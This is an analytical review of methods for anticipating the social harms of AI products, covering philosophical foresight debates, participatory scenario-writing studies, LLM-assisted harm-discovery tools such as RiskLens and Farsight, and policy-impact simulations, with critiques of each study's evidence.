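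*Ethical Foresight Analysis* (Floridi and Strait, 2020), a review of the field, explains that moral changes occur on three scales. Local disputes shift quickly, institutional rules more slowly, and abstract principles very slowly. Self-driving cars might first alter city planning, then insurance and accident law, and eventually ideas about who is to blame for a death. Successful methods tend to predict local changes more reliably because they involve fewer unknowns.

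In the false biography scenario, people might come to regard wrong answers as bad luck and expect the teacher to keep checking search results. Or they might grow so suspicious of answers without sources that no company dares to publish one. Brey objects that such a scenario predicts what people will argue about and how they will settle it, without establishing who is right. Even if everyone got used to false biographies, the teacher would still have lost the job. Scenarios are more useful for finding out which of today's protections rest on norms that the product may weaken.

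In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann objects more fundamentally to judging imagined futures. Nordmann argues that people in a transformed future will have fitted the technology into their lives and values, so judging it for them by our own values is paternalistic, and that we can't imagine ourselves as people with different experiences. Nordmann would rather treat imagined worlds as proposals that people can accept or reject today. The objection is serious for a scenario that runs for decades but has little force for a release next month, because the people affected are already alive and a company can ask them.

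### Limits inside companies

Floridi and Strait review six families of methods, including Brey's and the three that Brey criticises. The other two are group forecasts and the wider field of technology assessment. In the Delphi method, a facilitator questions experts separately and anonymously, looks for common themes, and repeats the questions until the list of likely outcomes narrows. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. Google and Microsoft have used them internally to predict launch dates, but Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using one to forecast a technology's ethical effects.

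They find several reasons why these methods fit companies badly. Few specify who should do the analysis or where in a large firm that person should work. A product sold worldwide reaches people who rank privacy and autonomy differently, and no forecasting method can determine whose ranking to use. Analysts also tend to assess a product as if its owner didn't matter. Facebook's announcement of a dating service raised questions about the company's other data that a small dating firm wouldn't have faced.

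Time and secrecy are harder problems. Interviews and focus groups are slow, and outsiders may reveal an unreleased product. Floridi and Strait doubt that any effective process can fully overcome these problems, though they suggest that simulated malicious users could do some of the work. They also cite Katie Shilton's finding that teams usually need a prototype before they can begin an ethical evaluation. By then, some of the choices they should question are already part of the product.

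TechEthos, a European research project, found other gaps when it applied Brey's method to climate engineering, extended reality and neurotechnology. Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, report that the method favoured experts, neglected benefits and left the time horizon unclear. They also replaced "likely" futures with "plausible" ones, because calling a future likely raises the question of who considers it so. The change makes room for more points of view, but it also makes the results harder to check, because an event's failure to happen counts much less against a claim that it was plausible than against a claim that it was likely.

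### Objections and the technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar sets out the main objections to this kind of work in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some critics object on moral grounds that ethicists who discuss what powerful AI might do must grant that it is or soon will be powerful, which supports AI companies' marketing. They also accuse ethicists of neglecting people whom AI harms now, and of dwelling on catastrophe while offering no guidance for the more likely futures in which society survives but changes irreversibly.

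The remaining objections concern knowledge. Forecasters often reason from a technology's properties straight to its effects, as if society had no influence on them. Among Lazar's several examples are writers who expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions by itself, and others who expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers. Still others, who feared that targeted advertising would control people's behaviour, took the advertisers' claims at face value, although research had found modest effects at most.

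Lazar's remedy is to stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. The systems under discussion must be plausible extensions of existing ones, and the surrounding institutions must stay roughly as they are. Within those limits, the ethicist identifies features that make a particular harm or benefit more likely, rather than predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out tasks for people will enter an economy dominated by large platforms, so Lazar expects them to push towards further concentration of power. Other forces, including regulation, could still prevent it.

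This answers the charge of determinism fairly well. Lazar thinks it also answers the charge of hype, since saying what would follow if a system had some ability doesn't advertise the system. That is less convincing, because marketers can easily repeat the claim without the condition. To the charge of neglecting present harms, Lazar replies that whether concern for one problem reduces concern for another is an empirical question, and that future harms may be worse.

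The horizon is also hard to place exactly. Lazar suspects that it includes even AI capable of transforming nearly every part of society, because companies would probably build such AI much as they build today's. But Lazar concedes that reasonable experts disagree.

Another complaint is that proponents seldom test their forecasts. Lazar acknowledges that it is hard to find a futurist who answers for past predictions. *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, objects that neither Brey nor later reviewers evaluate how well any forecasting method performs. Foreseeing an unknown side effect also requires two forecasts, one of the effect itself and one of what it will lead to. If each had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the other, both would be right only 36% of the time. The post concludes that the methods do no better than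 chance, but it gives no data for this either.

Nordmann also asks about the track record of Delphi studies and technology roadmaps, and would rely more on preparation. Firefighters, for example, train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant without predicting that one will. Fracking, by contrast, surprised assessors who were watching the newest technologies and overlooked an old idea.

Lazar's best evidence that foresight works is the history of discriminatory algorithms. Researchers warned early that careless machine learning would disadvantage minorities, proposed remedies and opposed some systems outright. The harm has been smaller than their warnings suggested, and Lazar credits the warnings. That may be right, since heeding a warning can prevent the harm it predicted. But the harm would also have been smaller than predicted if the warnings were exaggerated, and Lazar offers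 no comparison that would distinguish the two explanations.

The replies therefore don't answer the complaint about testing. The technological horizon makes forecasts more modest and easier to check, but nobody in this debate shows that they are more accurate than guesses. A team could start by recording a conditional forecast, such as how often the search engine will treat people who share a name as one person, and comparing it with the results after launch. Such testing would matter less for cheap precautions. If correcting a false biography costs little, the company should provide for it even when the risk is remote. But before taking an expensive precaution, such as cancelling the product to protect publishers, the company needs some evidence that the forecast is reliable.

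### Cards that set values against harms

Another test of such exercises is whether they change what designers do. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of materials for the earliest stage of a project, when changing direction is still easy. The toolkit has a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or generate, and 24 value-harm cards, of which 14 name values that a design should promote and ten name values that it should protect. Designers can place two of the values on the axes of a chart and see where their ideas fall.

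Thirty designers watched videos of the first version and rated it on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.47 for usefulness but 5.57 for likelihood of adopting it. Twenty-six hesitated because they would have to leave their usual software, and 21 disliked the sliders for scoring each value. One asked what separated a 5 from a 6 on trust. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the cards into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

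Twelve other designers then spent about 45 minutes each on a design task with the new version, followed by an interview. One had sketched a study assistant that suggested a break whenever it detected stress. Using the autonomy card, the designer saw that the assistant was making the decision for the student and restructured the idea. Another had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood, and added a shared feed after wondering whether people who see different neighbourhoods still live together.

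Designers who encountered the harm cards within the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who reached them later. The sample was small and the designers moved through the materials as they liked, so the difference may reflect the designers as much as the cards. No comparison group did the task without the toolkit. The survey measured designers' perceptions, and the interviews added their accounts and revisions from a single session. Since the ideas never became products, neither the survey nor the interviews could measure whether the cards prevented harm.

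The sessions also set aside time for reflection. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge that these interruptions might burden a commercial team with a deadline.

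## Scenarios written by people who will be affected

The designers who tried the value-harm cards had to imagine how students or neighbours would feel about their ideas. Researchers can also ask such people directly. In participatory scenario writing, people who may use a technology or live with its consequences write short stories about its future, and researchers look for patterns across the stories.

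### What experts miss, and what other people miss

Most assessments of AI's effects rely on specialists or existing literature. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) argues that this works badly for a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's effects depend on what people use it for and on the lives they lead, and specialists know only some of those lives. Specialists also have biases. The paper cites research showing that inventors tend to be too optimistic about their AI systems, even when the systems perform rather poorly.

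An engineer on the tourist app can look up its error rate in Armenian, but an interpreter knows how hospitals decide whether to book interpreters, and may be the first to see that hospitals would stop booking them if they had a free app.

People affected by AI systems can also miss risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 American adults, using scenarios based on reported incidents. Participants generally knew about failures that appear in a system's output, such as invented facts, but often not about failures that begin earlier, such as developers' careless collection and use of data. A patient can describe what it was like to receive a bad translation, but probably can't trace it to a lack of Armenian in the training data.

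### Collecting and sorting the stories

*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) used the method to study what generative AI might do to the news. The researchers recruited 156 residents of EU countries through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants. A third were news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology. An early trial had attracted too many people from poorer countries, where the fixed fee of £11 was worth more, so they set quotas by average national salary.

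Participants first read about what the technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing. They then wrote about 300 words of fiction on how it might create "risks or negative impacts" for the news in five years' time. Each story needed a setting in the writer's own society, characters with goals, and a plot that led to some effect. Because people in a pilot had struggled to write characters unlike themselves, news consumers in the main study wrote about a news consumer, developers about a developer and content creators about a content creator. The writers of the best tenth of the stories received a £2 bonus.

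Participants also wrote at least 50 words on what could reduce the risks in their story and who should be responsible. Finally, they considered whether the plot would change under a rule in the EU's draft AI Act that would require clear labels on AI-generated content.

The researchers wanted people's own ideas, so they blocked pasting and looked for signs of AI writing. The signs were a high score from the detection program GPTZero, a story finished in under 20 minutes, instructions read in under two minutes, and a structure typical of ChatGPT. They dropped 17 stories that showed at least two of these signs and 20 that were off topic, which left 119. Their caution seems reasonable, because in the study *The As-If Machine* (2026), 34.6% of people who wrote personal stories about policy with an AI's help said the AI had added things they didn't intend.

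The researchers then coded the stories, which means they labelled passages by theme. Two of them separately labelled the same 30 stories and compared their labels. One of the two then coded the rest, adding labels whenever something new appeared. In three long meetings, the whole team settled on a list of ten themes and fifty specific impacts.

### Readers, writers and developers

All three groups wrote about lost jobs, fake news and a divided public, but they differed in what else they noticed and in how much they trusted labels.

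| | News consumers | Content creators | Technology developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories analysed | 35 | 41 | 43 |
| Harms they stressed more than the others did | Distress, addiction, and not knowing which news to trust | Many particular ways in which journalism could get worse | Hacking and other security failures |
| Thought labels would be highly effective | 39% | 34% | 44% |
| Thought labels would not work at all | 15% | 29% | 18% |

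Those who doubted the labels said readers would stop noticing them, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets, and that malicious people would ignore the rule. Developers preferred technical remedies such as fake-news scanners, while content creators wanted stronger copyright. Some participants suggested ideas the researchers had not seen in the debate about the AI Act, such as letting only vetted staff use the technology.

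One content creator wrote about Marcos, who resists AI for a long time and thinks he can go on working as usual. Eventually nobody calls him any more, and he realises that he can't compete. The story describes him as an old, inefficient man who can no longer do much. A label such as "job loss" leaves out the most useful detail, which is that Marcos loses his work because people stop calling, so there is no dismissal for anyone to count. The same could happen to interpreters.

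The stories also show how harms come about. Pedro, a cunning character in a developer's story, will use any means to get what he wants. Alejandro, in a content creator's story, has to choose between using an unreliable AI and doing the research himself, which is slower. A label on AI-generated articles might make Alejandro more careful, but it would do little to stop Pedro.

Some of the differences between the groups come from the instructions. News consumers wrote about how news consumers feel partly because the researchers had told them to make one the main character, so the study can't fully separate the effect of what a group knows from the effect of whom it wrote about. The developers' concern with hacking and the content creators' concern with copyright are more likely to reflect experience at work. No story mentioned the environmental impact of AI, which experts often list. *Anticipating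 Impacts* suggests that this may be partly because the instructions pointed people towards the media.

### What Americans expected from chatbots

For the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues recruited 135 people in the United States. They removed 15 who had written about something else and contacted 16 whose stories looked like AI writing. Of those 16, 14 withdrew without disputing the suspicion, which left 106 participants. As in the earlier study, participants wrote a story of about 300 words set five years ahead, but this time the effects of "AI-based personal chatbots" could be good or bad. They then explained why those effects mattered to them and how the effects related to their values.

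Nearly half of the stories (47) described a benefit to individuals, while only five described a benefit to society. Forty described harm to individuals and 26 harm to society. People hoped for confidence, companionship, better health and faster work. They feared losing their jobs, their creativity, their ability to think critically and ordinary contact with other people. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people will want to use chatbots for their own benefit, which leaves open the question of who will deal with the harm to society.

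Most participants worried less about a chatbot malfunctioning than about what would follow if people came to depend on it. A developer who tested only the chatbot's replies could miss these effects, because there might be nothing wrong with any single reply.

In several stories the chatbot acted as a life coach, companion or therapist. This was good foresight, since Kieslich and colleagues presented the study in June 2024 and OpenAI remarked on the growth of deeply personal requests to ChatGPT the following year. But the participants also imagined many other futures, and OpenAI could not have learned from the study which of them to prepare for.

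Kieslich and colleagues are also interested in effects that hardly anyone mentioned. One person expected chatbots to lead people away from religion, and another thought they could help people with ADHD. The researchers recommend following up these ideas with the groups concerned, such as religious communities and patients. This is sensible, because a harm that few participants mention may still be serious for a small group.

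Kieslich and colleagues had less success linking the stories to the writers' backgrounds. The only statistically significant difference was that 59% of White participants described undesirable effects, compared with 44% of the others. But the analysis tested nine characteristics against two outcomes, and with 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. They call the sample too small for firm conclusions and the results exploratory.

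### How much say participants have

Scenarios have become much more common in computing research. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. They were selected from 555 records in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, covering work published between January 2015 and January 2025. Researchers published an average of two such papers a year from 2015 to 2020, but 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. All but one of the 21 papers about AI appeared in 2022 or later.

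The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to find out what people need and value. Twelve papers helped marginalised groups imagine the technologies they wanted. Ten aimed to provoke ethical reflection, including one that used the television series *Black Mirror* to teach computing students. Five explored reactions to novel products, such as a contraceptive implant with a microchip. Only ten papers, about one in six, aimed mainly to anticipate threats, such as the manipulation of people's senses in virtual reality.

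Barnett and colleagues also rated the papers on an existing scale of participation. In three of them, nobody outside the research team took part. The table shows the other 56.

| Level | What participants do | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, or comment on, what the researchers have prepared | 21 | Older adults say how a voice assistant should give health information |
| Include | Alter scenarios that the researchers began | 13 | Social housing tenants adapt an imagined smart home |
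| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Journalists help work out what a deepfake detector should do |
| Own | Lead the work and have authority over the outcome | 5 | Indigenous ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola imagine how technology could help them |

Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level. At the highest level, non-experts wrote all of them.

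By these definitions, the news and chatbot studies probably count as collaboration. Participants wrote every story, but the researchers chose the question, sorted the answers and decided what to do with them. A company could collect thousands of stories this way without giving the writers any influence over its product.

### From a flaw in the system to a harm

A story about a harm may not tell engineers which of their decisions caused it. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, therefore work in the other direction. They start with a bias, a flaw in how people build or use a system that makes it treat some groups worse, and ask participants what harm it might do. They use five types:

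- Representation bias comes from data that leave out or under-represent part of the population.
- Measurement bias comes from using a poor substitute for the thing that matters.
- Algorithmic bias comes from design choices that produce more errors for some groups.
- Evaluation bias comes from tests that don't resemble the people who will use the system.
- Deployment bias comes from using a system in a setting or a way its designers didn't intend.

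GPT-4 wrote a short scenario, called a vignette, for each bias in medical diagnosis and in hiring. The researchers paired each vignette with four roles, making 40 combinations. The roles were the patient or job applicant, a marginalised group of patients or applicants, the system's developer, and the hospital or company. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each judged two vignettes, choosing up to two harms from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

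Respondents associated the same bias with different harms in diagnosis and in hiring. For patients, between 47% and 80% of respondents chose worse health and well-being, which ranked first or joint first under every bias. For job applicants, they were most concerned about lost opportunities. For marginalised groups, they most often chose stereotyping in diagnosis and demeaning treatment in hiring. They thought developers could also be harmed, mainly through psychological strain in diagnosis and through extra work and lost opportunities in hiring.

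Such results could help a team early in a project. If people associate unrepresentative hiring data with lost opportunities for applicants, the team can examine its data while it is still easy to change. The lecture and vignettes partly make up for the blind spot that Li and colleagues found by telling participants about flaws they might never have noticed.

The links between particular biases and particular harms are much less certain. Only about 16 people judged each vignette, and Tantalaki and colleagues used a significance threshold of 10% without correcting for multiple comparisons. One link they highlight, between unrepresentative hiring data and "technology-facilitated violence" against the system's developer, is based on 12% of respondents, or about two people. They acknowledge that some students selected violence as a harm when the vignette contained none. They treat the weaker results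 as tentative and describe all the links as perceptions that don't establish causation.

ECHO also gives participants less freedom than story writing does, because the students could not add harms to its list. Marcos's silent phone would have been recorded only as "economic loss". Most of the students had also never been developers or hospital managers.

### How far the stories can be trusted

Harm to society appeared in about a quarter of the chatbot stories. This shows how many of the paid participants thought of such harm during a survey of about 45 minutes, not how likely the harm is. Kieslich and colleagues agree that some of the scenarios may be unrealistic, but they reply that the hopes and fears are real and that the stories show "where to look first". That is a fair defence, since a chatbot's developer can't test everything and has to choose what to test first.

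*Anticipating Impacts* suggests that experts or members of the public could next rate the stories for plausibility, severity and likelihood. This would help set priorities. But if only experts did the rating, they might discard the harms they had not thought of themselves.

The instructions influence what people write. Participants in the news study were asked only for harms. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes workshops where participants were asked for an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduces harm. Neither exercise can show whether people are hopeful or gloomy about AI. Participants in the chatbot study were free to write positive or negative stories, but their briefing listed inaccuracy and threats to privacy among the technology's limitations, and both appeared in the stories. Giving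 different briefings to different participants would show how much the briefing affects the stories.

Writers may also take their plots from the news. The researchers think all three groups in the news study wrote about disinformation and lost jobs because the public was already discussing them. In the chatbot study, people who followed AI news closely were no more or less likely to describe undesirable effects, as far as such a small sample could show. Nobody compared the plots with press coverage. Kieslich and colleagues believe some participants added their own thoughts and experiences to familiar issues. If so, the details of a story are more useful than its theme, since developers don't need a survey to learn that people fear for their jobs.

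The samples leave out many of the people with the most to lose. About nine in ten participants in the news study identified as White, and 71% had a university degree. The chatbot study required fluent English and access to an online panel, so a patient who depends on a nurse's translation app could not have taken part. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and recommend face-to-face workshops organised with non-profit groups.

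Coding also adds some uncertainty. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), 45 people described the possible benefits and harms of an AI system, and two coders sorted the answers by type. Their agreement on harms was 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If coders in other studies disagree as often, a difference of two or three stories between themes means little.

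There is very little evidence that such stories have changed a product. Researchers in the news and chatbot studies didn't give the stories to a design team and record what it did with them. Barnett and colleagues classified papers by purpose and participation, but didn't measure whether anyone altered a design. They quote a participant in one study who said that clients would love the process because it was so specific, but this doesn't show that a system changed. The study of the value-harm cards did count revisions, but only to sketches.

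Researchers have done more to connect scenarios with policy. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) proposes scenario-writing to address weaknesses in current impact assessments. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) uses GPT-4 to write scenarios and then rewrite them as if a rule were in force.

A trial with designers would be fairly simple. Several teams could work on the same product, half with stories from affected people and half with an expert's list of risks, and the researchers could compare the changes each team made to its design and tests. Collecting the stories need not cost much. The 156 participants in the news study received less than £2,000 in total.

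## Scenarios generated by language models or drawn from past incidents

Collecting stories from 156 people cost little, but researchers then had to read and sort them all. A language model can write as many scenarios in much less time. Public databases hold thousands of reports of AI systems causing harm, and a program can search them for cases involving systems similar to a new product. Since 2023, researchers have built several tools based on these two ideas.

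Most of the tools follow a similar sequence. The designer enters a short description of the product, such as "an app that translates speech for tourists". The tool then generates a list of possible uses, the people each use would affect and the harms they might suffer, retrieves similar past incidents, or does both. The designer deletes what is irrelevant, adds what is missing and ranks the rest. Some tools also suggest ways to prevent the harms.

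### The tools of 2023 and 2024

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) combines a grid with unfinished stories. The grid has a row for each stakeholder that the language model GPT-3 suggests and a column for each way the system might go wrong. Each cell holds the start of a story addressed to "you". In a hiring system, for example, you might be a qualified applicant whom the system has rejected. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and GPT-3 then complete each story by describing a harm. If the system instead accepts an unqualified applicant, the harm may fall on the company that hires them.

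The stories had to state what would happen after the system made its mistake. For example, the researchers specified that a program that looks for toxic language in employees' emails would notify the employee's manager. When they left such details out, both the crowd workers and GPT-3 tended to invent bad uses of the system instead of describing what its mistakes would do to people.

Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 harms for five imagined systems from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3. The two sources found similar numbers of unique harms but different types, so their combined list was more varied than either alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms and stakeholders they thought they would have missed. But they warned that the tool used to generate the harms could replace the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them, and they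 disagreed about whether designers should use it before or after thinking of harms themselves. Using it afterwards seems safer, since a designer who starts with a long list may not look beyond it.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) put their tool inside the software where people write prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into a translator or a writing tutor. They had interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harm while writing prompts.

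Farsight compares each prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the public AI Incident Database and shows a warning symbol if many are similar. Clicking the symbol opens the reports and a list of generated uses, sorted into intended uses, misuse and high-stakes uses in fields such as medicine and law. The high-stakes list might have made the tourist app's designers think of the nurse. Another click opens a tree that branches from the product to its uses, then to stakeholders and harms. The designer can edit or delete any branch.

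Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people who built AI prototypes at a large technology company. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms without help, which suggests they had learned more than the items on its lists. They also found it more useful than existing resources and paid more attention to the people who would use a product.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two other tools from 2024, each of which concentrates on one way of finding scenarios. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarises and sorts them. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and assigns each to a risk category in the EU's AI Act, which helps developers and compliance experts see which uses the law classifies as risky.

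### Finding a relevant precedent

A past incident is useful to a designer only if something similar could happen to the new product. An incident involving the same technology may not be relevant if the product had different users and safeguards, while an incident in another industry may reveal a weakness that the new product shares. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens to find the incidents that are relevant to a new product.

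Its collection contains 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products, and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. GPT-4o describes each product and incident by eight features: the type of technology, the kind of model, the field, the deployment setting, the scale, the intended users, the way people interact with it and the type of output. It must choose one value for each feature from a fixed list, which makes the entries easy to compare.

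RiskLens then scores each incident's relevance to the product:

score = σ(*β*₁*m*₁ + *β*₂*m*₂ + … + *β*₈*m*₈ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature, and 0 otherwise. The number *s* measures how similar their descriptions are in meaning. The weights *β* and the constant *b* come from training on examples, and the function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Of the eight features, the type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, and the way people interact with the product has the smallest, 0.489. An incident that scores 0.30 when the technologies differ would score about 0.58 if they matched and nothing else changed.

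The designer sees the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model explains why each one might apply, writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product, and suggests precautions. The screen also shows ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the designer can change.

Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler program that ranks incidents only by the similarity of the descriptions. For 50 products that were not in RiskLens's training data, they paired the two programs' top five incidents by rank. After they removed pairs in which both programs recommended the same incident, 246 remained. GPT-4o judged each pair without being told which program each incident came from, and picked RiskLens's incident in 212 pairs (86.2%).

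For Selzy, an email marketing tool, the simpler program chose a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. RiskLens chose a clearly more relevant case, in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. RiskLens did worse with Out Of The Blue, a business intelligence product that helps companies make urgent decisions. It chose a case about ChatGPT's use of conversations as training data, while the simpler program chose one about an insurer's AI that denied patients care. GPT-4o preferred the insurance case because it also involved automated decisions with serious consequences.

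The researchers trained RiskLens on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024. They later tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months, comparing only the top recommendation for each. GPT-4o selected RiskLens's recommendation as the better one for 128 of them (85.3%). The products had changed considerably. Autonomous agents, for instance, made up 1% of the original collection and 18% of the additions.

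### GPT-4o as teacher and judge

GPT-4o also supplied RiskLens's training data. It rated 50,000 product-incident pairs on six measures, including factual accuracy and relevance to the context, and RiskLens was trained to reproduce those ratings. The simpler program had no such training. The 86.2% figure therefore shows mainly that RiskLens had learned which incidents GPT-4o rates as relevant, and designers may rate them differently.

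One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's on 86%. If that rate held for all 246 pairs and every disagreement counted against RiskLens, it would still win about 72% of the comparisons. Human judges would therefore probably also prefer RiskLens to text similarity, although the only people who checked were its makers.

The test on later products also relied on GPT-4o's preferences. It showed that RiskLens could handle newer products, but not that it could predict what would go wrong with them. Researchers could use the dates in the collection to run a harder test, by finding products launched before November 2024 that later caused an incident and checking whether RiskLens would have recommended a similar case beforehand.

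In the user study, 21 graduate students and researchers familiar with AI drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said that their first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incident reports made it easier to defend. But the study had no control group, and no independent evaluators rated the plans. Participants might have improved their plans just by thinking about the product for longer, and Tang and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the changes to the recommendations alone.

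The participants' complaints were at least as useful as their ratings. They wanted to know which country's laws applied, what safeguards already existed and whether an incident had affected vulnerable people. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response, and GPT-4o then preferred the new version to the simpler program in 224 of 245 pairs (91.4%), up from 86.2%. But they had also added the participants' concerns to GPT-4o's judging criteria, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the new features alone. Not every concern had much weight in the retrained system. The country ranked 19th among the 21 features, although one participant had insisted that "country matters".

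### Stories for people who ignore the forms

Such tools help little if designers see no reason to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a study of responsible AI (RAI) practice at a technology organisation where this was the main problem. The researchers observed meetings and working sessions for about 22 hours and interviewed staff. The organisation had assessment templates, training and a governance team that coached people, but its data scientists largely ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template. One team filled in its forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

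*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which teams completed one of three well-known impact assessment forms for an imagined video chatbot, and concludes that such forms can help people imagine harms and reduce them. But the participants had set time aside for the exercise, and a data scientist with a client waiting may take the form less seriously.

Nahar and colleagues suspected that news coverage had led the data scientists to associate responsible AI only with race and gender, and so to dismiss it when a project involved neither. To counter this, they designed "sticky stories", which are meant to be surprising, concrete, severe, relevant to the reader's own project, and diverse in the people and harms they describe.

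In one example, David is the only employee who uses a building's accessibility lift. A maintenance program learns that the lift is rarely used and keeps delaying its repairs. The lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps David for hours. His account goes viral, and an investigation finds neglected lifts in dozens of other buildings.

To produce such stories, a language model first lists stakeholders, including unexpected ones, and writes a story for each combination of stakeholder and type of harm. It then writes less typical stories, using the earlier ones as examples of what to avoid. The program sorts the stories into ten groups by meaning and samples from the five smallest groups, which probably contain the most unusual stories. Finally, it makes the sampled stories more concrete and severe and selects the two with the worst harm.

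Twenty-nine practitioners tried the method on their own projects. Each completed one part of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment without stories, then another part with either sticky stories or plain stories that a model had written from a single prompt. The table shows the averages.

| | Group with plain stories | Group with sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
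| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Categories of harm found in the first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky-story group had found fewer categories in the first task, so it had more left to find. Even so, its members averaged more categories over the two tasks combined, 2.19 against 1.54 for the plain-story group. The extra time is harder to interpret because it includes reading. The two kinds of story were about the same length, but participants could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five. Still, people given plain stories mostly skimmed them, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a scenario as the answer.

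Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they had changed anything at work. The six people who replied from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three who replied from the other group reported less. Nine replies are too few to show a lasting difference, especially since people who had made changes may have been more likely to answer.

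### Whether severe stories distort judgement

The method discards typical stories and keeps the worst of the unusual ones, so a team that treats those two stories as a representative sample of what might happen will misjudge the risks. Nahar and colleagues chose severe outcomes partly because of research on the affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it arouses. The same tendency could make a team overestimate the risk in a frightening story. The experiment didn't measure how likely participants thought the harms were, so it can't show whether this happened.

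For David's story to come true, the program must neglect the lift, the building's managers must ignore David's complaints, the lift must fail on a particular day, and the account must go viral. Each added event makes the story more memorable but less probable. The program's neglect of the lift is much easier to believe on its own, and it is enough to justify changing the program. A team could reduce each story to the fault that starts it and estimate the likelihood of that fault separately.

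Some participants did something similar. One who worked on code generation called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", then acknowledged that a system might really work worse on code written by people who don't use English. Others may be less careful, especially if they have no experience of the harm described.

An exaggerated story may even make a team's estimate of risk more accurate if the team is convinced that nothing can go wrong. The greater danger is probably that such stories will distort how a team spends its time. If the tourist app's designers spend a week preventing a dramatic diplomatic incident, they may never test whether the app confuses "once a day" with "eleven", a dull mistake that could happen often. Memorable stories are better for finding new kinds of harm than for setting priorities among them, which requires evidence of how often each harm occurs,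 from tests or records of use.

### The same future with and without a law

Generated scenarios can also help people compare remedies. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos started with the fifty impacts that lay writers had described in the study of generative AI and the news. They had GPT-4 write three scenarios for each impact, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires certain AI systems to be transparent about their use of AI, and had it rewrite each scenario as if such a law were in force.

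Two researchers checked that the scenarios showed the intended impacts. They kept 117 pairs, covering 39 of the fifty impacts. Each of 234 people living in the United States rated three pairs, so six people judged each pair. Half saw the original version first, and the rest saw the rewritten one first. Participants rated each scenario from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people it could affect, and how specific the harm was to vulnerable people.

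On average, the law reduced severity by 0.38 points, from 3.66. It also led raters to think the harm would affect slightly fewer people. Raters found the original scenarios quite plausible (3.94) and the rewritten ones almost as plausible. The law's effect on severity varied by theme.

| Theme | Harms in the scenarios | Change in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Copyright problems only | −0.89 |
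| Autonomy | Loss of control or orientation | −0.72 |
| Labour | Lost jobs, lost revenue, changed roles | −0.63 |
| Politics | False news, manipulation | −0.56 |
| Well-being | Addiction, mental harm | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | Mistrust, fatigue, confusion | −0.36 |
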